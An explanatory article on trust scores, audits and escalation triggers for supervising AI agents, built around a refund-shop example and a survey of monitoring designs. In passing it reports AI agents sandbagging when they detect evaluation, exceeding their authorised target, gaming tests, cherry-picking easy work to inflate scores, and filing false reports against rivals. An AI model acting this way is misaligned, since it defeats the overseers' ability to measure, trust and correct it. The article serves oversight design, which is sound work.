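# Trust scores and human escalation triggers for overseeing AI agents

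## What trust scores and escalation triggers are for

Trust scores and escalation triggers are two tools for supervising AI agents. An agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and carries them out through other software, such as a payment system or a database. Organisations use agents largely to avoid having a person approve every step, so they must decide how much an agent may do alone. A trust score is a number that estimates, from an agent's past behaviour, how reliably it will behave in a particular kind of task. An escalation trigger is a condition that sends any action meeting it to a person.

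An imaginary shop lets an agent handle refund requests. The agent takes 400 actions a day and gets 2% of them wrong, which makes eight wrong refunds a day at $80 each. Having a person review an action costs $4. Staff also check ten randomly chosen actions a day. The people who run the agent (its operator) must decide what it may do in general (issue refunds or only draft them, and up to what amount), which actions a person should check before the money goes out, and when somebody should stop the agent altogether.

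Without review, the agent's mistakes cost the shop 8 × $80 = $640 a day. Reviewing every action costs 400 × $4 = $1,600 a day, so the shop would lose money on it even if the reviewers caught every mistake. Any savings must come from choosing which actions to check. The calculation would be very different for an agent that can delete a hospital's records.

Authority levels are sets of permissions an agent can hold, ranked from least to most authority. Promotion moves an agent up a level, and demotion moves it down. Escalation means passing an action or decision to a person. A few papers use "escalation" to mean giving an agent more authority, which is nearly the opposite and is called promotion here. A trigger, in the broad sense, is any condition that causes an escalation, a block or a stop.

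### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is what somebody expects of the agent, while trustworthiness is how the agent will actually behave. The distinction comes from research on older machinery, which *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews. The paper treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person towards a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, and it also depends on factors such as workload and whether there is time to switch the machine on.

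People misuse a machine when they trust it to do more than it can. Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. People also leave useful machines idle when they trust them too little, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers.

Both errors cost the refund shop money, even when the operator reasons correctly from the wrong estimate. An operator who believes that the agent errs 0.5% of the time expects to lose $160 a day but loses $640. One who believes the error rate is 10% expects to lose $3,200 a day, so they order a review of everything and spend $1,600 a day to prevent $640 of harm.

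A trust score is such an estimate, and it can be wrong in the same two directions. Nobody at the shop can look up the true error rate of 2%. The ten random audits find a wrong refund about once every five days, so the evidence comes in slowly.

Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. If the score is the share of correct actions, the refund agent scores 0.98 and an agent that makes three times as many mistakes scores 0.94. A manager who glances at a dashboard may well treat the two as the same. Lee and See also distinguish three grounds for trust: how a machine has performed, how it works, and what its designers intended it for. A score based on the agent's record covers only performance. An agent that applies the refund policy properly can get the same score as one that pays everyone but has so far met mostly honest customers.

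### The loop

Trust scores and escalation triggers form a loop. Suppose an agent proposes a refund. If the refund meets a trigger's condition, it goes to a person, who approves, corrects or refuses it; otherwise it goes through. The operator then updates the agent's score using evidence such as the reviewer's decision, a later complaint from the customer or the result of a random audit. If the score crosses a threshold, the agent's authority changes, which affects what actions it can propose next and what evidence the operator will get from them.

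Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, describe a recent system that automates most of this. AgentCap is a layer of software between an agent and its tools. It keeps a score *t* between 0 and 1 for each agent, starting at 0.8, and by default updates it like this:

- after a normal outcome, *t* becomes *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*);
- after an anomalous outcome, *t* becomes 0.7*t*.

Anomalous outcomes include calls that AgentCap refuses and completed calls that the surrounding software labels as suspicious. Three in a row lower the score from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses its permission to change data after the second, and after the third AgentCap revokes all its permissions and confines it to a sandbox, an isolated environment. The score recovers much more slowly than it falls, and an agent at 0.56 needs 79 normal outcomes in a row to return to 0.8.

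The resulting number is not a probability. Suppose AgentCap scored the refund agent, its mistakes came evenly at one in every fifty actions, and the software labelled each mistake as anomalous. The score would eventually swing between roughly 0.68 and 0.48, although 98% of the agent's actions were right. A calibrated estimate, one that matches observed frequency, would stay near 0.98. AgentCap's rule is better suited to cutting off an agent quickly when an attacker may have taken control of it. Depending on the settings, the sandbox closed after one to ten anomalous outcomes across the 23 configurations that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried.

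AgentCap also has no human review step. When a call fails a check, AgentCap refuses it, logs it and lowers the trust score. This works when the check is nearly always right about what to refuse. But refund requests are often arguable, and refusing them outright turns away some customers who were owed their money.

### Judging the agent and judging the action

The loop contains a slow judgement about the agent and a fast one about a single action. The slow judgement draws on hundreds or thousands of past actions to set the agent's authority. The fast one has to finish before the action takes effect.

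A good score cannot replace the fast judgement because the score is an average. The refund agent's 98% applies equally to all 400 of today's actions, so it doesn't help find the eight bad ones. The agent's record may also have recently stopped being relevant. AgentCap focuses mainly on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a document or message and the model follows it as an instruction. An agent with no past errors can still follow such an instruction in the next email it reads.

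AgentCap checks every call against seven conditions, all of which must hold. The trust score is one, and another is that the agent is not already in the sandbox. The other five concern the request and the session, including where the details of the request came from. If the recipient of a payment appears only in untrusted text, AgentCap refuses the payment however high the agent's score. In tests on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of simulated tasks with planted attacks, no attack succeeded against the model GPT-5.4 with AgentCap in place. These were single runs and involved no deployed agent. They tested all the checks together, so the result doesn't measure how much the trust score contributed.

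The fast judgement also has a blind spot, which NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) illustrates with a personnel worker. (NIST is the US standards institute; "zero trust" is an approach to network security in which being inside the network is not enough to get access.) The worker normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, but one day the same account requests more than 100. Each request is within the worker's permissions, so a system that evaluates requests in isolation may miss the change. Where the infrastructure allows it, NIST prefers a system that keeps the account's history and can therefore raise an alert.

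The refund agent could also go wrong without any obvious sign. If a software update raised its error rate from 2% to 6%, it would issue 24 wrong refunds a day, costing $1,920. Each might look just like the refunds that went through last week, so the change would show up only in the accumulated record.

Several designs link the two judgements with a formal rule. In *SoK* (2025), a survey of mismatches between trust and authorization in language-model agents, an action may run only if its risk is strictly below the current level of trust. The risk is the largest of three component scores, so low scores on two components cannot offset a high score on the third. Lasting changes such as deleting data raise the risk, as do effects that reach beyond a single user's session. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) gives each permission its own trust threshold and recalculates which permissions to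 grant at every step, so a permission lapses as soon as trust drops too low for it.

These rules need trust and risk to be on a common scale. A trust level of 0.9 and a risk of 0.4 are comparable only if somebody has worked out what both numbers mean in terms of harm. If higher trust allows riskier actions, an inflated score will also let through risky actions that an accurate score would have blocked. This is a good reason to keep some triggers that no score can switch off.

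### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well a trigger works. The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful actions that it stops, and the rest are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that it flags. Suppose the shop adds a trigger that flags 40 of the refund agent's 400 daily actions:

| | Wrong | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 34 | 40 |
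| Not flagged | 2 | 358 | 360 |
| Total | 8 | 392 | 400 |

The catch rate is 6 out of 8, or 75%. The false alarm rate is 34 out of 392, just under 9%. A trigger can get a perfect result on either rate alone, by flagging everything to catch every mistake or flagging nothing to avoid false alarms.

This trigger would be worth having. Reviewing 40 actions costs $160 and the two missed mistakes cost another $160, so the day's total is $320, half the cost without review, assuming the reviewer recognises all six flagged mistakes. But 34 of the 40 flagged actions are fine, even with a false alarm rate that sounds low, because acceptable actions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. A reviewer who mostly sees good refunds may start approving too readily. If the reviewer approves three of the six mistakes, the total rises to $560 and the saving falls from $320 to $80.

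The table also shows why the shop needs random audits. Of the flagged actions, 15% are wrong, compared with 2% of all actions. An operator who based the trust score only on flagged actions would put the agent's error rate at more than seven times its true value. The ten audited actions avoid this bias because staff pick them at random, whether or not a trigger fired.

### Where the ideas come from

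Putting a number on trust is an older idea than the agents described here. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, set out how one software agent might decide whether to cooperate with another. Trust runs from −1 up to, but never reaching, +1, because Marsh regarded complete trust as "blind trust", acceptance without any thought. He separated general trust in an agent from trust in a particular situation: he would let his brother drive him to the airport but not fly the plane. Cooperation goes ahead when situational trust exceeds a threshold:

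threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust) × importance

If competence and trust add up to 1 and the importance is 1, doubling the risk from 0.5 to 1 doubles the threshold from 0.5 to 1. So trust scoring required more trust for higher stakes from the start. The formula gives odd results once trust turns negative. With a risk of 1 and a sum of −0.5, the threshold is −2, which even a completely distrusted partner would meet. Marsh himself marked such results as not sensible, and he tried the scheme only on simple simulated agents. Later methods, such as the beta reputation system, calculate trust from counts of good and bad outcomes.

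Automation researchers such as Lee and See studied the trust that pilots, ships' crews and factory operators place in machines. They examined whether people's expectations matched how the machines performed. By that standard, a trust score fails if operators ignore or misread it, even if the calculation is sound.

The practice of judging each request by its risk comes from computer security. Under traditional rules for classified information, people get access if they have the right clearance and a need to know, whatever the circumstances. *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* proposed that a system should instead estimate the risk of each request in real time and compare it with a limit set in policy. If the risk exceeds that limit, a sufficiently pressing need can still justify access, though a supervisor may have to vouch for the need. The system records each decision and uses it to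 adjust later ones. Robert McGraw of the US National Security Agency presented the model at a workshop in September 2009.

The RAdAC proposal thus included the fast judgement, the human decision and the feedback well before language-model agents existed. But full implementation was expected in 2016 or later, and the paper listed meaningful and consistent risk calculations among the things engineers still had to develop.

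## Choosing what to score and what counts as evidence

The refund agent's 2% error rate applies to a specific combination of a language model, the instructions the shop wrote for it (the prompt), the tools it can call and the permissions that limit those tools. Changing any of these may change the error rate, so a trust score should describe the whole combination doing one kind of task.

### What the score describes

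The software around a model, called its scaffold or harness, controls what text the model receives at each step, carries out its tool calls and handles retries. The scaffold can change a model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark. The model scored 45.9% with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own, Claude Code.

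The gap can be much larger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

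τ-bench is closer to the refund shop. It simulates customers who want to return goods, change orders or cancel flights. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models with four scaffolds each on 15 of its retail tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. Some of that may be luck, since the paper puts the noise in a single trial at about two tasks.

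The kind of task also matters. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on the retail tasks, 68% to 61%, but lost on the airline tasks, 40% to 48%. An operator who used retail scores to choose between these two models for airline work would have picked the worse one.

So if the shop replaces the model behind its refund agent, gives the agent a new tool, or assigns it to warranty claims, the old 98% is only a starting guess for the new arrangement.

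### Sources of evidence

Completed tasks are the easiest evidence to collect, but an agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 check each conversation for six faults: breaking a policy, misstating one, claiming actions that never happened, misreporting data, ignoring the customer's wishes and leaving questions unanswered. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and the domain, contained at least one. Counting only successes without these faults cut Mistral's retail score from 68% to 16% and put it behind Kimi, which scored 27%. The team also read all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. Because they read only flagged conversations, this check measures false alarms but not the faults GPT-5 missed.

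A single success is also weak evidence that the agent would succeed again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task. They scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task the agent completes every time scores 1, but one it completes four times out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low in all the models, even the newest.

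A log of rule violations can catch problems that a completion count misses, but only if they break a written rule. A plain count of violations also treats a late reply and a leaked card number alike, so Rabanser and colleagues weight each violation by severity, using 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. To get their safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. This score can still hide differences in severity, because an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks and one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks both score 0.99.

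Human overrides come from real work, but they depend on the supervisor as well as the agent. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code use, new users let the agent run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more often when something looks unusual. The same agent would therefore get different numbers of overrides from different people. At the refund shop, a reviewer who recognises three of the day's six flagged mistakes would record half as many overrides as one who recognises all six, making the agent look twice as good.

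Audit samples avoid much of this but produce evidence slowly. The shop spends $40 a day on ten audits. After 30 days, it will have found about six errors in 300 actions, which is consistent with a true error rate of roughly 1% to 4%. It has little practical chance of finding rare errors. A mistake that occurs once in 10,000 actions would happen at the shop about every 25 days, but the audits would find one only about every 1,000 days.

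Planted cases help with rare errors, since the operator can insert a forged receipt at any time and see what the agent does. They can also test reviewers. But the operator chooses the mix of cases, so the pass rate doesn't estimate the error rate in ordinary work. The agent may also recognise a test. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments in which language models detected that they were being evaluated or deliberately underperformed.

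The "known" answer may also be wrong, which makes an agent that is confidently right look overconfident. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The models' accuracy was higher on those 26 than on the full set, and their stated confidence matched their results better.

Pre-deployment tests are the only evidence available for a new agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The improvement is large, but OpenAI wrote and ran the test itself, and an operator's own tools and tasks may lead an agent to exceed its authorisation in ways the test doesn't cover.

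Many safety tests put multiple-choice questions to the bare model instead of testing an agent. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model scoring 90% on a bias test could score 99% on the same questions without the answer options. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that such answers are poor evidence of how an agent will act, because an agent receives different inputs, produces different outputs and interacts with its surroundings. The paper concedes that its case is preliminary. An agent may also pass a test by finding a way around it.

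Finally, an operator can ask the agent how confident it is. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read finished data analyses and estimated how many of 100 reruns would reach a more positive conclusion. The rank correlation between its estimates and what other runs found was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when they contained none (1 would be a perfect match).

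Rabanser and colleagues report that newer models are better calibrated but not always better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. That ability generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. If an agent stated 98% confidence for every refund and 98% of them were correct, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence, like an average score, wouldn't identify the bad ones.

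### Errors that nobody flagged

Scoring only the flagged actions makes the refund agent look far worse than it is. Counting every unflagged action as a success errs in the other direction, because it records missed mistakes as successes. The shop's trigger catches six of the day's eight mistakes, so the recorded error rate would be six in 400 actions, or 1.5%, instead of the actual 2%.

With this second method, a trigger that misses more mistakes produces a better score. If the trigger caught only two mistakes a day, the apparent error rate would fall to 0.5% while customers received just as many wrong refunds. An operator who responded by loosening the triggers would find even fewer errors, and the score would rise again.

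Random audits break this loop because the chance of checking an action doesn't depend on the trigger. Over 20 days the agent takes 8,000 actions and gets 160 wrong. The trigger flags 800 actions, including 120 of the wrong ones. Staff audit 200 actions, of which about 20 are flagged (three of them wrong) and 180 unflagged (one of them wrong). These are the average results:

| Method | Errors counted | Actions counted | Error rate |
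|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged actions only | 120 | 800 | 15% |
| All actions, with unflagged ones assumed right | 120 | 8,000 | 1.5% |
| Random audits only | 4 | 200 | 2% |
| Flagged actions plus scaled-up audits of the rest | 160 | 8,000 | 2% |

The last method uses all the shop's data. Reviewers found 120 errors among the flagged actions. The shop also audited 180 of the 7,200 unflagged actions. Each audited action represents 40 unflagged actions, so the one error found in the audits counts as 40.

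The audits won't always find exactly one missed error. In more than a third of such 20-day periods they would find none, and the estimate would drop back to 1.5%. If they found two, it would be 2.5%. More audits or a longer period would make the estimate steadier. These estimates also assume that reviewers and auditors recognise every mistake they look at.

Designers can easily build the selection problem into a score by accident. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a "precision" measure that falls as an agent has to reverse a larger share of its actions. By default it equals 1 − (share of actions reversed ÷ 0.05), with a minimum of 0. The agent would score 0.6 if the shop noticed all eight wrong refunds each day and had the agent reverse them, 0.9 if the shop noticed only two, and 1 if it noticed none.

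### One number or several

Once an operator has measured several things, they may want to combine them in a single number, usually a weighted average. Suppose that safety has a weight of 20% and everything else shares the remaining 80%. An agent that scores 0 on safety and 100 on the rest gets

0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100 = 80

That puts it ahead of an agent that scores 75 on everything, including safety. Even with a 50% weight on safety, the unsafe agent would still score 50.

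The usual remedy is a floor, a minimum score the agent must reach on one measure regardless of its average. With a safety floor of 70, the unsafe agent fails and the other passes. Cao and colleagues apply a stricter rule by multiplying task success by six pass-or-fail checks, so failing any check makes the result zero. They acknowledge that this treats minor and serious violations alike. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average and report it separately, because an average could hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and disastrously the other 1%.

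A composite with a built-in floor comes from Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, a project carried out under an internship programme of India's IT ministry. AgentAudit reads the record of a finished task and gives ten scores from 0 to 100, which it combines using these default weights:

| Part | What it checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Whether the prompt still matches the user's intent | 0.15 |
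| Tool correctness | Whether the tools returned the right information | 0.15 |
| Planner | Whether the plan was logical and efficient | 0.10 |
| Tool selection | Whether the agent chose the right tools | 0.10 |
| Tool invocation | Whether it gave them the right inputs | 0.10 |
| Alignment | Whether its safety reasoning was sound | 0.10 |
| Memory | Whether it retrieved accurate memories | 0.08 |
| Tool faithfulness | Whether its answer matched the tools' output | 0.08 |
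| Security | Whether it resisted six kinds of attack | 0.08 |
| Execution integrity | Whether it worked in the expected way | 0.06 |

With these weights alone, an agent that scored 0 on security and 100 on everything else would get a total of 92. AgentAudit therefore caps the total at 30 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity is 29.9 or lower.

The cap stops applying at a security score of 30, so raising that agent's security score from 29.9 to 30 would lift its total from 30 to 94.4. The security score is a weighted average over the six kinds of attack, so an agent could fail completely on four of them and still reach 30. Alignment has no cap, so an agent that scores 0 on it can still get 90 overall.

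Nag and colleagues tested AgentAudit on five models, each of which attempted nine simulated tasks once. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every attempt, including its own, and had the highest average score, 95.1. Some of AgentAudit's labels are hard to reconcile with its scores or with the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 on an email task containing a planted instruction, but AgentAudit labelled its behaviour "unsafe compliance", meaning that it understood a malicious instruction and followed it. Two models received the same label, with scores of 90 and 91, on a trip-planning task that contained no attack. Nag and colleagues say the weights still need empirical calibration, and nobody has compared the scores with how the agents behave in later work.

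### Keeping the scores separate

Sato's proposal keeps its measures apart when it matters most. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and represents one person's proposal rather than an adopted standard. The draft has five dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1:

- self-assessment (weight 0.30): whether the agent's stated confidence matches whether the policy software permits its actions;
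- judgement (0.25): whether it escalates at the right moments, going by what the person then decides;
- effectiveness (0.20): how often it reaches its goal;
- precision (0.15): how rarely it has to reverse its own actions;
- adaptability (0.10): whether it adjusts after a refusal.

The draft uses the weights to compute a composite score for people to read, but no automatic change of authority can rely on that score alone. Before the system can recommend promotion, every dimension must reach its own threshold, so a zero on one would block promotion however good the average. Each dimension must also draw on at least 20 sessions. After the system recommends promotion, a person must approve it.

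These thresholds are only as reliable as the evidence behind them. Self-assessment treats a permitted action as a correct one, although a refund can be within the agent's limits and still go to the wrong customer. The judgement score falls sharply if the agent asks for urgent help and nobody answers in time. It also falls slightly when a person approves a request within 30 seconds, on the assumption that the request was trivial. A careless reviewer can therefore lower the score of an agent that was right to ask.

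Sato gives a worked example with invented values and no test results. The imaginary agent has a precision score of 0.90 after one reversal in 47 actions, though the draft's default formula would give 0.57. Later, after 30 sessions, it has a judgement score of 0.88, based on three escalations. The draft also gives each agent one set of scores for all its work, though the security section recommends separate records for different kinds of work.

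Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind take that separation further by distinguishing an agent's reputation, meaning its public track record, from the trust someone needs before handing it a particular task. An agent may have an excellent reputation and still not be trusted enough for a high-stakes task. They suggest replacing a single reputation score with a portfolio of digitally signed credentials, each attesting to the agent's trustworthiness in a specific context, such as translating legal documents.

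One reason is that an agent can inflate a general score by accepting only easy work. Suppose 300 of the refund agent's daily requests are routine, with a 1% error rate, and 100 are disputed, with a 5% error rate. Together they give the eight mistakes in 400, or 2%. If the agent began declining the disputed requests, its overall error rate would halve to 1% even though its work had not improved. Separate credentials for routine and disputed refunds would stay the same.

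Tomašev and colleagues propose the portfolio but have not tested it. Each credential would also need its own evidence, so there would be less evidence for each one. Only two or three of the shop's ten daily audits would cover disputed refunds, and those audits would find a mistake about once every eight days.

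## Calculating a trust score from an agent's record

The calculation has to show how much evidence is behind a trust score, because some scores are based on very little. An agent that passes 10 out of 10 audits and one that passes 1,000 out of 1,000 both have perfect records, but only the second gives its operator much reason for confidence.

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a reputation system for online trade between strangers. The system treats the agent's true success rate as unknown and calculates how plausible each possible value is.

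### Counting successes and failures

The calculation starts from a prior, which is what the operator assumes before seeing any evidence. The usual choice is a uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the plausibility of a success rate *p* is proportional to

*p*^*r* × (1 − *p*)^*s*

This curve is a beta distribution with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1. The trust score is its mean:

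score = (*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

The uniform prior therefore has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the agent's record. A new agent scores 0.5, and ten successes out of ten bring it to 11/12, or 0.92. After 30 days of audits, the refund agent has about 294 successes and 6 failures, which gives 295/302, or 0.977. Jøsang and Ismail rescale the result to run from −1 to +1, which gives the same agent 0.954. Scores from two systems can't be compared directly unless both use the same scale.

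An operator who already has evidence about an agent can use a different prior. Suppose the agent passed 95 of 100 tests before launch and the operator decides that a test counts a tenth as much as an audited refund. Adding 9.5 successes and 0.5 failures gives a starting score of 0.875 instead of 0.5. After the 300 audits the score is 0.976, almost the same as without the tests, so the prior matters mainly in the first weeks.

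A language model can help with the counting. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapts the beta system to language models that negotiate with one another. The model reads the public transcript, counts the good and bad observations about each counterpart, and cites the rounds that support them. Ordinary code then calculates the score. A shop could have a model sort customer complaints in the same way. Staff could check its counts against the complaints, which they couldn't do if the model gave only a score of 0.93.

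### Why the lower bound matters more than the mean

The mean can favour an agent that nobody has checked much. The 5% lower bound is more cautious because, given the prior and the record, there is a 5% chance that the true success rate is below it. You can calculate it in most spreadsheets with the inverse beta function, using 0.05, *r* + 1 and *s* + 1.

| Successes | Checks | Mean | 5% lower bound |
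|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 92 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 294 | 300 | 0.977 | 0.961 |
| 990 | 1,000 | 0.989 | 0.983 |

The agent with ten perfect checks ranks slightly above the one with 92 out of 100 by the mean, but well below it by the lower bound. If the shop used the mean and gave more authority to any agent scoring above 0.9, the agent with ten checks would qualify even though it could easily be wrong a fifth of the time.

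The operator can also use the gap between the two columns to decide what to do next. An agent at 0.92 and 0.76 needs more checks before anyone can judge it. The refund agent's gap is already small, so further audits will mostly confirm that it gets about 2% of refunds wrong.

### How many clean checks are enough

Suppose the shop wants to show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of *n* checks in a row without a failure would be 0.99^*n*. The shop needs this chance to be at most 5%:

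*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.07

At 95% confidence, 299 clean checks are enough to show a failure rate below 1%. For a rate below 0.1%, the same calculation with 0.999 in place of 0.99 gives 2,995. Dividing 3 by the target failure rate gives nearly the same numbers. The beta system needs one check fewer in each case, because its uniform prior adds one imaginary success. At ten audits a day, 299 checks take about 30 days and cost $1,196, while 2,995 take about 300 days and cost $11,980.

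Even an agent that fails 0.5% of the time, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 checks without a failure. The shop can allow for one failure if it plans from the start to run 473 checks, which takes about 47 days.

The operator shouldn't restart the count after each failure and wait for 299 clean checks in a row, because such a run will eventually happen by luck. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% would get one after about 1,900 checks on average, or a little over six months. The beta score avoids this problem if the operator keeps all the failures in the record.

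### Weighting by severity

A wrong $400 refund does more harm than a wrong $5 one. Jøsang and Ismail let each piece of feedback carry a weight *w*. A fully satisfactory transaction adds *w* to *r*, a bad one adds *w* to *s*, and a half-satisfactory one adds *w*/2 to each. They suggest basing the weight on the transaction's value, so that trivial sales have little effect on a reputation. They describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by making honest sales and rating each other favourably.

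The weights have a side effect, because the formula treats a weight of 20 as 20 separate observations. Ten correct refunds with a weight of 20 each would give a lower bound of 0.985, when ten actions really support only 0.76. Dividing every weight by the average weight fixes this example, but one large refund can still dominate. If nine refunds have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 20, the usual formula for effective sample size gives

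(9 × 1 + 20)² ÷ (9 × 1² + 20²) = 841 ÷ 409 ≈ 2

The ten refunds provide about as much evidence as two equally weighted ones. A simpler approach is to keep separate counts for small and large refunds and calculate a lower bound for each.

No weight makes this method work for a rare catastrophe. Suppose the refund agent could delete the shop's customer database, which would cost $800,000. That equals the cost of 10,000 wrong refunds, so a designer might record a deletion as 10,000 failures. If the agent deletes the database once in 100,000 actions, the average loss is $3,200 a day, five times the loss from wrong refunds. But a deletion happens only about once every 250 days, and until the first one, the agent has the same score as an otherwise identical agent that would never delete the database.

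Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 299,572 actions without a deletion, or about two years of the agent's work. Even that record would be weak evidence if the agent had rarely been in a situation where deleting the database seemed useful. Counting a deletion as 10,000 failures lowers the score sharply, but only after the database is gone. In contrast, 10,000 wrong refunds at eight a day would take more than three years to build up, which leaves plenty of time to notice and fix the problem. The shop should therefore withhold permission to delete the database, or have a person approve every deletion, whatever the agent's score.

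### Assumptions behind the numbers

The calculation treats each action as independent, but agents often make mistakes in batches, for instance when one misread policy affects every refund in a session. Suppose the shop audits 300 refunds from 30 sessions of ten, and the refunds in a session are always all correct or all wrong. The shop then has only 30 independent observations, so if every refund is correct, the lower bound is 0.91 instead of 0.99. Sampling across many sessions and days reduces the problem. Copies of one model can also share a weakness, so combining their records may overstate the evidence.

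The agent and its work must also stay the same, because a new model, prompt or mix of requests can make the old record irrelevant. A forgetting factor, which shrinks old evidence at each update, helps the score adjust to such changes. Even a long good record can't guarantee good behavior, because an agent may behave well until it has earned enough trust to exploit, as the eBay sellers did.

Finally, the labels must be correct. If auditors recognise only half of the refund agent's mistakes, they record an error rate of 1%. After 10,000 audits the lower bound would be 0.988, although the true success rate is 0.98. More data makes this worse by narrowing the range around the wrong number. If planted cases show that auditors catch a share *c* of wrong refunds and wrongly fault a share *f* of good ones, the shop can correct the recorded rate:

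true error rate = (recorded rate − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*)

With *c* = 0.5 and *f* = 0, the correction changes a recorded 1% to 2%. The correction is only as good as the planted cases, and it becomes unstable when *c* is close to *f*.

A trust score should also weight each result by the strength of the check behind it, as *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes. In the paper's example, one agent has 10 security audits checked only by automated scanners, and another has 30 checked by human experts, with 85% success. The design favours the second agent for an important security audit.

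A plain beta score would not necessarily do so. If the scanners passed all ten of the first agent's audits, its lower bound would be 0.76, against about 0.71 for the second agent. Counting each scanner pass as a fifth of an expert check lowers the first agent's bound to 0.37, but that weight is arbitrary. Chishti and colleagues only rank the checks from weak to strong and leave measuring their strength to future work. They also haven't tested the design.

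### Reports from other agents

An operator can also use reports from others who have dealt with the agent. These are most useful when the agent is new to the operator, or in a marketplace where each buyer sees only a few of a seller's transactions. The reports should cover similar work with a similar set-up, and they should be independent, since two reports of the same incident add only one observation.

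In the beta system, combining reports simply means adding up their successes and failures. Jøsang and Ismail discount each report according to the reporter's own record. If the reporter has *R* good and *S* bad outcomes, a report of *r* successes and *s* failures counts as

*r*′ = 2*Rr* ÷ [(*S* + 2)(*r* + *s* + 2) + 2*R*]

successes, and the same formula with *s* in place of *r* on top gives the failures. Suppose another shop reports 990 good refunds and 10 bad ones, and its own record is eight good outcomes and none bad. The report counts as 7.8 successes and 0.08 failures, so the new agent starts at 0.89. However many refunds the other shop claims to have seen, its report can never count for more than eight observations. After 300 audits of its own, the refund shop would hardly notice the difference.

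The formula uses the reporter's general reputation, but an agent that handles refunds well may still lie about its competitors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated groups in which half the agents were bad actors and any agent could report another for breaking the rules. A single report removed the accused agent from the game. Some of the bad actors were models they had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, but not on false reporting.

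In simulated markets for advertising and chatbots, these models filed false reports against competitors, and the mechanism removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In a simulated fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because removing agents that overfished helped everyone else, including the reporter. Ye and Steinhardt then scored each agent's reliability over time and made the penalties grow with repeated false reports. Their best mechanism removed half as many good agents as the simple mechanism while catching the same share of bad ones.

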